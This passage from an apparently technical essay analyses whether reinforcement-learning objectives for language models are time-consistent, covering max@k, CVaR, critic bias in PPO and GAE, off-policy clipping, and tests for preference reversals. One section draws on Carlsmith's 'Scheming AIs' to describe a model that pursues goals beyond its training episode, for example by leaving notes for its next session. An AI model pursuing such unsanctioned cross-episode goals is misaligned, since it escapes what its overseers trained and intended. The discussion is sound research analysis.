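| Always take the sure 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.5 |
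| Always gamble | 0.609 | 0.4375 |
| Best mixture | 0.616, gambling 72% of the time | 0.55, gambling 40% of the time |

The preference changes because the value of one attempt depends on the other. When attempts start from the prompt, the other one earns 0.6 half the time, in which case a guaranteed 0.5 adds nothing. After a restart, both attempts begin at the choice, so neither can earn 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues' gradient makes this dependence explicit by weighting each response by roughly how much it would raise the best reward among k − 1 others. At the best mixture from the prompt, the sure option and the gamble each raise the other attempt's reward by 0.135 on average. At the best mixture after a restart, each raises it by 0.15.

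Their experiments included a graded reward that gives correct mathematical answers between 0.5 and 1 point, depending on length. The results resembled those for pass@k, where models generally did best when trained and tested with the same k. None of the experiments restarted responses partway through. The plan made at the prompt is right for a deployed system that always samples complete attempts from the prompt, but a system that branches from the middle of an episode needs the other plan.

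### Risk measures and fixed utilities

A developer may care about the worst outcomes instead of the best. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Static CVaR applies this measure once, to the total reward of the episode. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) states that static CVaR is time-inconsistent.

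The same episode shows why, if the gamble now pays 1 with probability 0.8. Let α be 0.5.

| Behaviour at the choice | CVaR from the prompt | CVaR after a restart there |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamble | 0.48 | 0.6 |

Measured from the prompt, the gamble's worst half is a 10% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 0.6, which excludes the wins. After a restart, the worst half is a 20% chance of 0 and a 30% chance of 1, so it now includes wins.

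In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) point out that most static risk measures lack the averaging property that keeps expected reward consistent. Several published methods tried to restore backward planning for CVaR by tracking a changing risk level alongside the state. Hau and colleagues proved that these methods can return a suboptimal plan, however finely they divide the risk levels.

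The same flaw appears in the example above. These methods search for the division of the worst half between the two branches that gives the lowest value, and let the agent pick its best action separately for each division. This gives 0.56 for the episode, but no real plan scores above 0.5. A real agent must choose one plan before it knows how the worst half will divide, because the division depends on the plan.

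Another approach does work. CVaR equals the highest value, over all thresholds z, of

z − (average shortfall below z)/α.

For a fixed z, this is the average of a fixed function of the final reward. With z = 0.5, the sure option has no shortfall and the gamble has an average shortfall of 0.1, so the sure option is better both from the prompt and at the choice. The restarted run has to keep the threshold from the start.

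In general, an objective that maximises the average of a fixed utility U(R) passes the restart test, whether the utility is cautious or risk-seeking, because U(R) is another score for the finished transcript. If the utility applies to points that add up during the episode, a restart has to keep the points already earned.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use a utility of this kind. Their objective for each prompt is

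(1/κ) · log(average of exp(κR)),

which is close to the average reward when κ is near 0 and approaches the maximum as κ grows. The logarithm is increasing, so it doesn't change the best plan for a prompt. In the max@2 example, this objective prefers the gamble when κ is above about 2.2 and the sure option when it is below. The cutoff is the same from the prompt and after a restart, because the 0.6 branch adds the same amount to both options. A KL penalty would bring back the conflict described for GRPO's standard deviation.

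Jiang and colleagues chose this objective to help models explore. In one test with 100 actions, the policy started concentrated on an action with a reward of 0.6, while the best action had a reward of 1. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, but training with κ of at least 4 found the best action. Each action had a fixed reward, so the best policy was the same for every κ and only the path of training changed. On mathematics benchmarks, their method improved pass@k over GRPO and maintained or improved accuracy per attempt. A developer who wants more varied attempts can therefore use a consistent objective, although it won't match max@k exactly.

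### What happens after the terminal reward

Training episodes end with a terminal reward, after which the environment usually resets. In deployment, files, saved notes and users remain, and one task can affect the next.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two concepts of an episode. The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developer calls an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly penalises a model for failing to optimise. The two don't necessarily match. In Wei and colleagues' separate training with per-turn rewards, for example, the incentivized episode is a single turn, even though the conversation continues.

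Carlsmith tests the match with a simple game. Each day, an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and each day counts as an episode. If training rewards the agent only for points it gets on its own day, the agent should learn to take the point. Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which simple policy-gradient agents did so.

Carlsmith was unsure whether receiving 10 points could still reinforce the generous habit that produced them. It can't, on average, with a plain policy gradient. The agent inherits the same points whatever it does today, so they drop out of the average update, as rewards earned before the current token do, leaving only the 1 point for taking.

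Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes learned to cooperate almost 90% of the time. If cooperative days tend to follow one another, Q-learning credits cooperation with points that were earned by cooperating the day before. Selecting among whole agents by their later performance can also favour cooperation.

GRPO could even discourage helping later sessions if a developer put consecutive sessions in the same group. In a group of eight, giving the next session 10 points lowers the current session's reward by 1 point and raises the group mean by 1.125, so the current session's advantage falls by 2.125 instead of 1. Standard GRPO avoids this by starting every episode in a group from the same state.

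An agent can have a short horizon and still be time-consistent. Suppose tidying its files lowers a coding agent's chance of success on the current task by 0.05 but raises its chance on the next task by 0.3.

| Rewards that count | Plan for three tasks | Does the plan change later? |
|---|---|---|
| Current task only, with a new episode for each | Never tidy | No |
| All three tasks | Tidy during the first two | No |
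| Current task and the next one | Tidy during the first, not the second | Yes, the agent also tidies during the second |

The first two objectives favor different choices about tidying, but each favors the same choice throughout its own episode. Replacing one with the other changes the horizon. The last objective always extends one task ahead, so it fails in the same way as the agent with a fixed look-ahead in the first section. Once the second task begins, the third task counts and tidying becomes worthwhile. Developers who train an agent on linked tasks can avoid this by giving the whole series one fixed end.

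A terminal reward can also account for effects that come after the episode ends, without making the episode longer. For example, a grader could inspect the files an agent leaves behind and predict how easy they will be to maintain.

A model can have goals for what happens after an episode even if training gives it no direct incentive to. Carlsmith describes a model that is trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes and learns the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time. That goal could earn the same reward in training as the goal of getting coins only within the ten minutes, so training would not directly correct it. If such a model leaves itself a note for its next session, it is pursuing a goal that extends beyond the episode, but its preferences need not have changed.

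## Checking approximation errors

An objective can pass all the earlier checks and still produce an inconsistent policy, because training only approximates the best plan. The critic may be wrong, the same weights have to handle every prefix, some prefixes never come up in training, and the data may come from an older version of the model.

Approximation errors would disappear if training used an exact critic, unlimited fresh data and a separate set of probabilities for every prefix. The best max@2 plan would still change after a restart, because that change comes from a flaw in the objective. A better critic or more data can therefore fix only the approximation errors.

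### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO usually calculates advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots. With a terminal reward and no discount, it has two steps:

1. For every token, take the critic's prediction after the token and subtract its prediction before it. For the last token, use the actual score in place of the later prediction.
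2. A token's advantage is its own change plus all later changes, with a change l tokens later multiplied by λ^l. The decay parameter λ lies between 0 and 1.

When λ is 1, the changes add up to the final score minus the prediction before the token. The update is then right on average, however inaccurate the critic is, because the prediction acts only as a baseline. When λ is 0, only the token's own change counts, so the update depends entirely on the critic.

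With an exact critic, λ doesn't change the average update. Later changes in the critic's value estimates average to zero whichever token the model picks (the no-drift property), so shrinking them with a smaller λ only reduces noise.

Now suppose the critic predicts 0.5 after every prefix. The only change is R − 0.5 at the last token, and a token 100 places earlier receives 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of it. In general, if a token changes the chance of success but the critic's predictions reflect this only m tokens later, the token's average advantage is λ^m times its true effect.

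Schulman and colleagues describe GAE similarly, as treating changes in the critic's prediction as rewards and discounting them more steeply. As long as the critic stays fixed, these substitute rewards are a fixed function of the text and GAE discounts them by a constant factor, so the substitute objective is time-consistent by the argument for constant discounts. A poor critic therefore makes the update follow the wrong objective, but that objective may still be time-consistent.

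### How critic bias shortened responses

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) found that PPO with λ = 0.95 made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worse at competition mathematics. The model's responses became much shorter soon after training began, although the grader checked only the answer.

Critics often start as copies of a reward model, which can bias their predictions. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it gives low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's initial predictions therefore rise along the response, and early tokens get advantages that are too high.

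A bias that was the same for every available token would cancel out in the average update, so the harm comes from treating stopping and continuing differently. Suppose the model can answer now and succeed 60% of the time, or reason for 200 more tokens and succeed 80% of the time. The critic predicts 0.2 now, and its predictions would rise steadily to 0.8 during the extra reasoning. Answering now has an average advantage of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Reasoning raises the prediction by 0.003 per token, and with λ = 0.95 the weighted sum of these increases is only 0.06, so the update favours answering now. With λ = 1, reasoning would have an advantage of 0.6 and the update would favour it.

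VC-PPO makes two changes. Before training the policy, it trains the critic on the final scores of responses from the fixed starting model. This stopped the collapse in response length. It then uses λ = 1 to calculate the critic's training targets but keeps a lower λ for the policy. With a lower λ for the critic, the targets for early tokens would consist almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions, so its errors would persist.

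With a context of 8,000 tokens, PPO solved 5.6% of the AIME competition problems, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With 16,000 tokens, GRPO reached 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. The policy still benefited from some decay, scoring 41.3% with its λ at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99, but only 29.4% at 1. At 1, the added noise outweighed the benefit of removing the bias completely.

### Adapting the decay to the response's length

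*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) kept both changes and made λ depend on the response length l, with λ = 1 − 1/(αl) and α = 0.05. In a 10,000-token response, λ is 0.998, and a token 100 places from the end receives 82% of the terminal signal directly instead of 0.6%. The table shows the model's AIME 2024 score with one component removed at a time.

| Recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
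| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO with a fixed λ | 45 |
| DAPO, which has no critic | 50 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

An adaptive λ can create a new inconsistency if the critic is poor, because the rate of decay depends on the length of the whole response. Suppose α = 0.5 and the critic always predicts 0. After 9,000 tokens, the model can finish in 100 more tokens and succeed 75% of the time, or in 1,000 more and succeed 85% of the time. Decay reduces these success rates to 0.73 and 0.70, so the update favours the shorter continuation. If training restarts at this point and counts only the tokens after it as length, the values are 0.10 and 0.11, so the update favours the longer one. With an exact critic, the choice of λ would again have no effect on average.

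The first token of a long response receives about e^(−1/α) of the terminal signal directly. For VAPO, this share is about two billionths, so its early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic. With α = 1.5, it is 51%.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, varied α and the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs. Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so a method that falls behind as batches grow is probably limited by bias. In mathematics training with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 once batches reached 1,024 responses, but only matched PPO with α = 0.5 and 1.5. On longer command-line tasks, GRPO needed 2,048 episodes per batch to match PPO. A critic can therefore be useful despite its bias when episodes take a lot of compute and batches are small.

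### Newer critics

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the critic predict the score only once, from the prompt. Every token's advantage is the score minus this prediction. This is similar to GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, but it needs one response per prompt instead of a group. The prediction is only a baseline, so its errors can't bias the average update.

Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% with PPO, 57.4% with GRPO and 58.1% with SPPO. SPPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic scored 58.6%. SPPO also reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster. The PPO runs used λ = 1, so decay can't explain their lower score. The token-level critic's values separated correct from incorrect responses only near the end of the response. With λ = 1, that failure adds noise but no bias, which suggests that noise was the main problem.

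Other recent designs try to make token-level predictions more accurate:

- *Le Critique* (2026) gives the critic information that the policy can't see, such as a solution. The baseline stays unbiased if, given the prefix, this information is independent of the token the model picks next.
- Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, have the critic reason in text before it predicts a value, and condition it on the current policy.
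- Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, update the critic twice for every policy update and freeze its attention layers. Their 30-billion-parameter model scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, against 95.0% with one critic update and 90.6% without the freezing.

Hou and colleagues also tried one prediction per turn, much as Turn-PPO does. After 400 steps, this version reached at most 87.3%, compared with 89.8% for token-level predictions, so a coarser critic isn't always better.

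### One parameter for two choices

Even exact updates can't reach the best plan if the network can't represent it. Suppose episodes reach a common prefix 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. Action A always succeeds at the common prefix and always fails at the rare one, while action B does the opposite. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing A at both. The success rate from the prompt is

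0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p,

so training moves p to 1 and the model succeeds 90% of the time. At the rare prefix it always fails, whereas a run restarted there would move p to 0 and always succeed.

The objective is consistent, because if each prefix had its own parameter, the best plan from the prompt would choose A at the common prefix and B at the rare one. The two prefixes are different texts, so no information has been lost, but this small network can't make different choices at them.

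Training weights the difference a choice makes at each prefix by how often that prefix comes up. If A were better by only 0.05 at the common prefix (90% of cases) and B by 0.6 at the rare one (10%), the weighted differences would be 0.045 and 0.06, and training would choose B at both prefixes.

Saving the rare prefix as an extra prompt also changes the compromise. In the original example, once more than 44% of episodes start from the prefix, training switches to B and the success rate from the original prompt falls from 90% to 10%. A large language model has enough parameters to separate many such cases, so its conflicts are likely to be partial. But the rare prefix supplies little of the training signal, so the model may learn the exception late or never.

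### Starting from a bad beginning

The policy gradient weights each prefix by how often rollouts reach it. The model's behaviour on prefixes that rollouts never reach depends on what it has learned from other prefixes. Several experiments have tested this by making a model continue from a poor prefix.

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) took the first 15% of wrong responses to AIME 2024 problems and had the same models continue from there. Accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points, although each model was tested on only ten problems. When parallel attempts exchanged summaries as they worked, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 7.8 points instead of 19.9, without further training.

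How soon the damage appears varies. *Re²* (2026) found that for most wrong responses, keeping just the first 20% reduced accuracy significantly. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still did well when continuing from the early parts of failed AIME 2026 attempts, but its success rate dropped sharply at some later point. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also found a substantial drop after slightly altering a correct first step to make it wrong, though the model hadn't written the altered step itself.

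In principle, a model with enough tokens left could ignore a bad beginning and solve the problem from scratch, so much of the fall in its chance of success occurs because it doesn't follow the best continuation. But some fall is inevitable for any imperfect model. Its chance of success stays the same on average as it writes, so if that chance rises along responses that succeed, it must fall along those that fail.

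Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tested whether training helps. They took problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at least 121 times in 128 attempts. For each problem, they cut one of the rare wrong responses at a point where the model recovered about half the time. They then trained the model with Dr. GRPO, using the problem and the wrong beginning as the prompt. The table shows accuracy on 131 test questions, with and without the first 30% of an earlier response. The fixed-cut version always kept the first half of the wrong response.

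| Training | No beginning given | Wrong beginning | Correct beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Same problems, from the prompt | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Harder problems, from the prompt | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong beginnings, chosen cut | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Wrong beginnings, fixed cut | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Training on wrong beginnings reduced the fall in accuracy from 12.0 points to 6.5 or 3.3. Training on harder problems raised accuracy from the prompt by a similar amount but made the fall larger, so higher accuracy from the prompt doesn't guarantee better recovery. On five full benchmarks with no beginning given, training on wrong beginnings raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 44.5%, and a second round with new wrong beginnings raised it to 45.0%.

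The trained models gained less from correct beginnings. This may be because a model uses the same weights whether or not the earlier text is correct, so a habit of doubting that text, which helps after a mistake, hurts when there is none. The experiment doesn't establish the cause, but it does show that developers can safely train on saved prefixes in at least some cases, as expected with Dr. GRPO's time-consistent objective.

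A model's apparent plan can also shift without any mistake in the text. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models for sequences of random numbers and tried to predict later numbers from the models' internal activations. Early in a sequence, the predictions were poor even for nearby numbers, but they were much better once the models had written more. The researchers suggest that this is because human-written prompts are less familiar to a model than its own text. In another task, one model had to continue numbers drawn from a distribution with a mean of 10. Its first number averaged −1.9 after genuine samples and 9.4 after samples it had produced itself. These experiments involved no reinforcement learning, so such a shift isn't evidence of an inconsistent reward.

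### Rollouts from several versions of the model

Long episodes take very different amounts of time, so many developers train asynchronously, updating the model while some episodes are still running. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of a batch with responses from model versions 5 and 7 that is used to update version 8. A single rollout can also mix versions. In *Li²SAO*'s (2026) system, generation pauses when new weights arrive, then resumes from the same prefix with the new version.

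If one version of the policy starts a rollout and another finishes it, the rollout may abandon an approach halfway because the policy changed. This isn't evidence that either version would change its own plan.

Old data can, however, push the update in the wrong direction. In the two-token tree, A was worth only 0.27 when the model wrote C after it one time in ten, compared with 0.55 for B. If the old version behaved that way and the current version writes C nine times in ten, A is now worth 0.83, but the old rollouts still give A a lower value than B. Switching versions partway through a rollout can even help here, because when the old version writes A and the current version writes the next token, the rollouts give the correct value of 0.83 for A.

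The exact correction multiplies each rollout by an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability when it was generated. After A, this ratio is 9 for C and 1/9 for D, which brings the value of A back to 0.83. But the weight for a long response is the product of its per-token ratios, so if each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely than before, the weight is about 21,000. A few rollouts can then dominate the update.

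PPO and GRPO instead weight each token by only its own ratio. This corrects for how often the model chooses A but still estimates A's value from the old continuations, as 0.27. The update then favours tokens that would be best if an older version of the model finished the response. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) calls GRPO's objective ill-posed because the reward is for the whole response while the weights apply to single tokens. Its own method uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is more stable but also isn't the exact correction. In the example above, the weight is 1.01 instead of 21,000.

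### What clipping does to the average update

Clipping adds its own bias. Suppose a token has no effect on success and its advantage is equally often +0.5 and −0.5. Its probability has risen by half since the rollout, so its ratio is 1.5. With a clipping limit of 1.2, PPO drops the update when the advantage is positive but keeps it when the advantage is negative. The average weight is −0.375 instead of 0, which pushes the token back towards its old probability. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) identifies the same bias. Clipping thus acts somewhat like a penalty for departing from the version of the model that generated the data.

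Hou and colleagues drop tokens with extreme ratios, whatever the sign of the advantage. This removes the push in the example, but the tokens that have changed most then get no update at all. In their asynchronous runs, GRPO with ordinary clipping collapsed after about 160 steps and a VAPO baseline after about 90, while their full method trained stably for about 1,000. They accept some bias to get this stability, as in the earlier case where a biased KL penalty stabilised asynchronous training. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a large model's training, describes a milder method, which keeps every token but limits its weight to between 0.2 and 5.

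The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, even with identical weights. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers want to filter out these numerical differences and separately limit how far the policy has moved. To do both, the training software needs to calculate probabilities using the model version that generated the rollout, but the system may have discarded that version by the time the rollout arrives.

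Many systems replace the old version of the model with a newer one or a blend of old and new. The two ratios still multiply to the correct total, but each now mixes numerical error with real change. The clipping limit set in the code also no longer matches the actual limit on the update. For example, if the replacement's probabilities are halfway between the old and current ones on a logarithmic scale, a clipping limit of 1.2 allows a total ratio of 1.44.

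Guan and colleagues compared three solutions on a 30-billion-parameter model trained for customer-service tasks. On the retail part of one benchmark, the model succeeded 65.4% of the time with a newer version as the substitute, 67.8% with a moving average of recent versions and 69.7% with the exact old probabilities. Keeping the exact old versions needed 76 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 15 for the moving average. All three runs used rollouts at most three versions old, so the comparison doesn't show how well the moving average would work with older data.

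## Testing a trained model for reversals

Researchers can also look for reversals in a trained model, but they can't rule them out by fitting a reward to the model's behaviour and checking that the model maximises it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, token-level rewards and optimal soft values correspond one to one, so every language model is the optimal policy, under a KL penalty, for some token-level reward.

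A reward that makes a given model π optimal is easy to construct. If each token's reward is β log(π/π_ref), the soft Bellman equation gives every prefix a value of zero, and the optimal policy is π itself. This holds even for a model that drops its plan at every third step, because the reward is built from that model's own log-ratios and so favors dropping the plan.

The test is informative only if the score depends on an outcome that many different texts can produce, such as whether a program passes its tests. Moving the reward to the end isn't enough, because only one path leads to each text, so a grader could add up the token rewards and assign the total to the finished text.

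The ten-turn game in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* has outcomes of this kind, because many routes lead to the same final number. Suppose a player can end on 4 or 6, and picks 6 after one route and 4 after another. If the score depends only on the final number, both choices can be optimal only if 4 and 6 have the same score.

Testing whether a player's choices fit a ranking is more informative when the toy environment has more outcomes. Three outcomes make three pairs, and six of the eight possible patterns of choice fit some ranking, so a player who picks at random passes 75% of the time. A random player passes 12% of the time with five outcomes and about 0.015% of the time with eight. To test consistency over time, the tester offers each pair both on the first move, which commits the player to one outcome, and on the last turn.

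Failing the test shows only that the player isn't maximising a score over those outcomes. Its choices may also depend on how it reaches them. Passing doesn't show that the player plans ahead, since a player following a memorised table of moves can also pass.

### Offering the same choice twice

Suppose a coding agent will have to choose between a thorough repair and a quick one at step 30. A test for a reversal could go as follows:

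1. Fix the outcome measure, such as whether hidden tests pass at the end, and give the model the same facts about both repairs each time.
2. At the start, have the model choose a repair for step 30. Software carries out this choice when the agent gets there.
3. In a separate copy of the task, bring the model to step 30 without giving it any information that bears on the choice.
4. Offer the choice again.
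5. Repeat both versions many times and compare how often the model picks each repair.

The early choice has to be binding because otherwise it may only be a prediction of the later one, and a model can predict its own behaviour badly without reversing its choice. The copies have to be separate because a model that sees an earlier choice in its transcript may repeat it just because it is there.

Tools make step 3 harder because a tool's random reply gives the model new information. The tester can hold the tool's replies fixed or ask the model at the start to make a choice for each possible reply.

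Several other differences between the two moments can look like a reversal:

- **Stated budget.** Both questions should give the same number of tokens remaining at step 30. A model that misjudges its limit may hurry, as Anthropic's model did in Devin.
- **Prefix origin.** The first 30 steps should be the model's own, because models can respond differently to text they didn't write. A poor beginning can also change which repair is better, so the tester should measure both success rates from the actual prefix.
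- **Length.** Irrelevant text of the same length before the early question shows whether a long context alone changes the answer.
- **Wording.** Both questions should use the same words, with each option first half the time.

The order of the options can strongly affect a model's choice. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time. It was mostly responding to the position of the options rather than being undecided. A tester who changed the order between the two questions could mistake this effect for a reversal.

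### How many samples the test needs

If a model picks the thorough repair 90% of the time at both moments, one early sample and one late sample still disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The tester therefore has to compare frequencies. For frequencies p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of samples at each moment is

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

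| Thorough repair, chosen at the start | Thorough repair, chosen at step 30 | Samples at each moment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | About 680 |
| 90% | 80% | About 200 |
| 90% | 70% | About 60 |

These numbers are for independent samples. If the tester takes ten samples from each task and the correlation between samples from the same task is 0.3, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% then takes about 730 samples at each moment, or 73 tasks. Using the same tasks at both moments can reduce the number required.

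If the model picks the thorough repair 80% of the time instead of 90%, its behaviour has changed but not reversed. A reversal requires the frequency to fall below 50%, and distinguishing 40% from 50% takes about 200 independent samples. A tester who checks 20 steps at the 5% level should expect one false alarm on average.

### Trajectory Bellman residuals

Developers who have the training recipe can run further checks. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, R minus β times the summed log-ratios equals the soft value W(prompt), so it is the same for every response to a prompt. The table shows this quantity for the two-token task in the section on the KL penalty.

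| Response | Full gradient | Exact local penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A, then success | 0.871 | 0.701 |
| B, then success | 0.871 | 0.931 |

The local penalty leaves a gap of 0.23. If the calculation starts after the first token, either method gives the same result for success and failure, so the error is in the choice of the first token.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, turn this identity into a training method, TBRM. The loss for each response is

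(V + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − R/β)²,

where V is the log of the sum of the exponentials of the model's logits for the first token. V serves as the model's own estimate of W(prompt)/β. The expression in brackets is the trajectory Bellman residual, the sum of the errors in the soft Bellman equation over the whole response. It is zero for every response at the optimum.

TBRM needs only one response per prompt and uses no critic or importance weights. Yuan and colleagues also prove that a model's shortfall on the penalised objective is at most 2β times the size of its average residual, taken over either its own responses or the optimal policy's, whichever is larger. A developer can directly measure only the average over the model's own responses.

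When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on about 17,400 mathematics problems with one response per prompt, TBRM averaged 42.9% on six benchmarks and PPO averaged 41.9%. With four responses per prompt, TBRM averaged 45.4% and GRPO 44.1%. TBRM, which directly penalises departures from the identity, can therefore compete with the usual methods, although these benchmarks don't test for reversals.

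Residuals are harder to interpret in a model trained some other way. Adding a constant to all the logits changes V but not the model's behaviour, so the developer has to compare responses to the same prompt, as in the table above. Random tool replies also make the residual vary between responses, even at the optimum.

A large spread may just mean that training stopped early. Yuan and colleagues used a β of 0.002. With that β, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the summed log-ratios of a right and a wrong response should differ by 500 at the optimum. A model can be far from that optimum and still have no tendency to change its plans.

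### Predictable drift in value estimates

A developer can also check whether a critic's predictions drift predictably. The true chance of success under a fixed policy never does. If the critic predicts 0.7 at a set of prefixes and 80% of the continuations succeed, its predictions there are too low. Such drift is a fault in the critic and isn't direct evidence about the model's plans, but it can bias the update when GAE's λ is below 1.

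Many critics inherit this fault from reward models, whose scores for unfinished text can be almost meaningless. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven standard reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Given two complete responses, the models picked the better one 84% to 94% of the time. Given only the first half of each, they picked it 48% to 60% of the time, and chance is 50%.

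Nikulkov's method adds two training penalties, one for the difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and one for the difference between neighbouring scores. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to between 58% and 89%, and final accuracy hardly changed. The largest model's halfway accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9%.

Higher accuracy doesn't rule out drift, so Nikulkov tested for it separately. Scores rose for preferred responses and fell for rejected ones. Even a perfect predictor would show this pattern, because sorting responses into preferred and rejected uses information that isn't available until the end. A better test is whether the current score predicts its later change. It did, with high scores tending to rise further and low scores to fall further, so the intermediate scores were not extreme enough.

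These scores can still be useful in training. In one experiment, using a frozen copy of the new reward model as PPO's critic gave validation scores comparable to those of ordinary PPO and reduced peak memory by 27%.

### Restarting a small training run

A developer can also run the restart test by actually training two copies of the same checkpoint, one from the original prompts and the other from a chosen prefix. Both copies get the same recipe and number of updates. The second copy starts with the remaining budget, the token count, the reference policy and any points already earned. The developer then compares how likely each copy is to write the planned continuation.

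If the copies differ, the objective may be inconsistent, or the first copy may not have found the best continuation yet. The developer can tell which by inserting the second copy's continuation into the original plan and scoring the result from the prompt. If the score rises, the original training was unfinished. Unfinished training probably explains the gains from training on failed beginnings with Dr. GRPO, because Dr. GRPO's objective is consistent.

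If the new continuation scores higher after a restart but lower from the prompt, the objective itself is inconsistent. The sure option in the max@2 example from the section on multi-turn episodes shows this pattern. The right answer to that example is known, so a small run on it is useful for checking the method.

### Twenty chances to claim a reward

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model could claim 1 point and end the episode, or keep waiting. If it never claimed, it received 2 points at the end. They ran 84,540 trajectories with eight models. On average across the experimental conditions, the models claimed early 17.6% of the time, including 6.2% at the first step.

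The claims at the first step may show impatience, but they aren't reversals, because the model had not yet chosen to wait. Impatience doesn't explain the later claims. If weights depend only on delay, the immediate point always has a weight of 1, and the weight of the final 2 points rises as the end approaches, so a model that waits at first has more reason to wait later. This is also true under the hyperbolic rule from the gym example. An exponential discounter would claim at the first step if its factor were below about 0.966 per step, and otherwise it would never claim.

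Later claims could have at least three other causes. One is sampling noise, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.5 and their choices were therefore somewhat random. A constant 0.7% chance of claiming at each of the remaining 19 steps would produce as many later claims as the study found. But a constant chance would not explain why the claim rate of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, rose again near the end.

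Persona prompts are another possible cause. The odds of claiming at a given step were 8.65 times as high when the prompt described a child as when it described an adult, and 5.6 times as high for a senior. A persona that craved marshmallows had about four times the odds of one with no stated craving. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed both the age and craving personas, almost every model waited until the end. A model that plays an impatient child may be following its instructions consistently.

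The models' preferences might also have changed during the task. Fatigue was the main reason given in 19.7% of late claims, and explanations for early claims cited impulse more. But Bogdanov and colleagues don't treat these explanations as evidence of the cause, and think the models probably learned how people talk about self-control. They also didn't ask the models at the start what they would do at a later step, such as step 15, so there is no earlier plan to compare with the later choice.

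The study also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Its eight models differ in size, data and training, and it does not compare any of them with a version from before reinforcement learning. The models' results varied widely, with GPT-4o-mini producing 15 of the early claims whose explanations the researchers could classify and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite producing 4,545.

### Estimates of discounting and planning

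Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured discounting with a questionnaire designed for people, which has 27 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The questionnaire is based on hyperbolic discounting, which weights a payment D days away by 1/(1 + kD). The models' k was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a payment loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and about 77 days for people.

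The estimates were not stable. Reasoning step by step before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

A low rate doesn't rule out reversals either. With k = 0.005, $100 today is worth more than $110 in 30 days, which has a present value of $95.65. Delaying both payments by 300 days changes their present values to $40 and $41.51, so the preference switches. A questionnaire that always offers the smaller payment immediately can't detect the switch. The tester has to delay both payments, ask for a choice, and then ask again when the smaller one is due.

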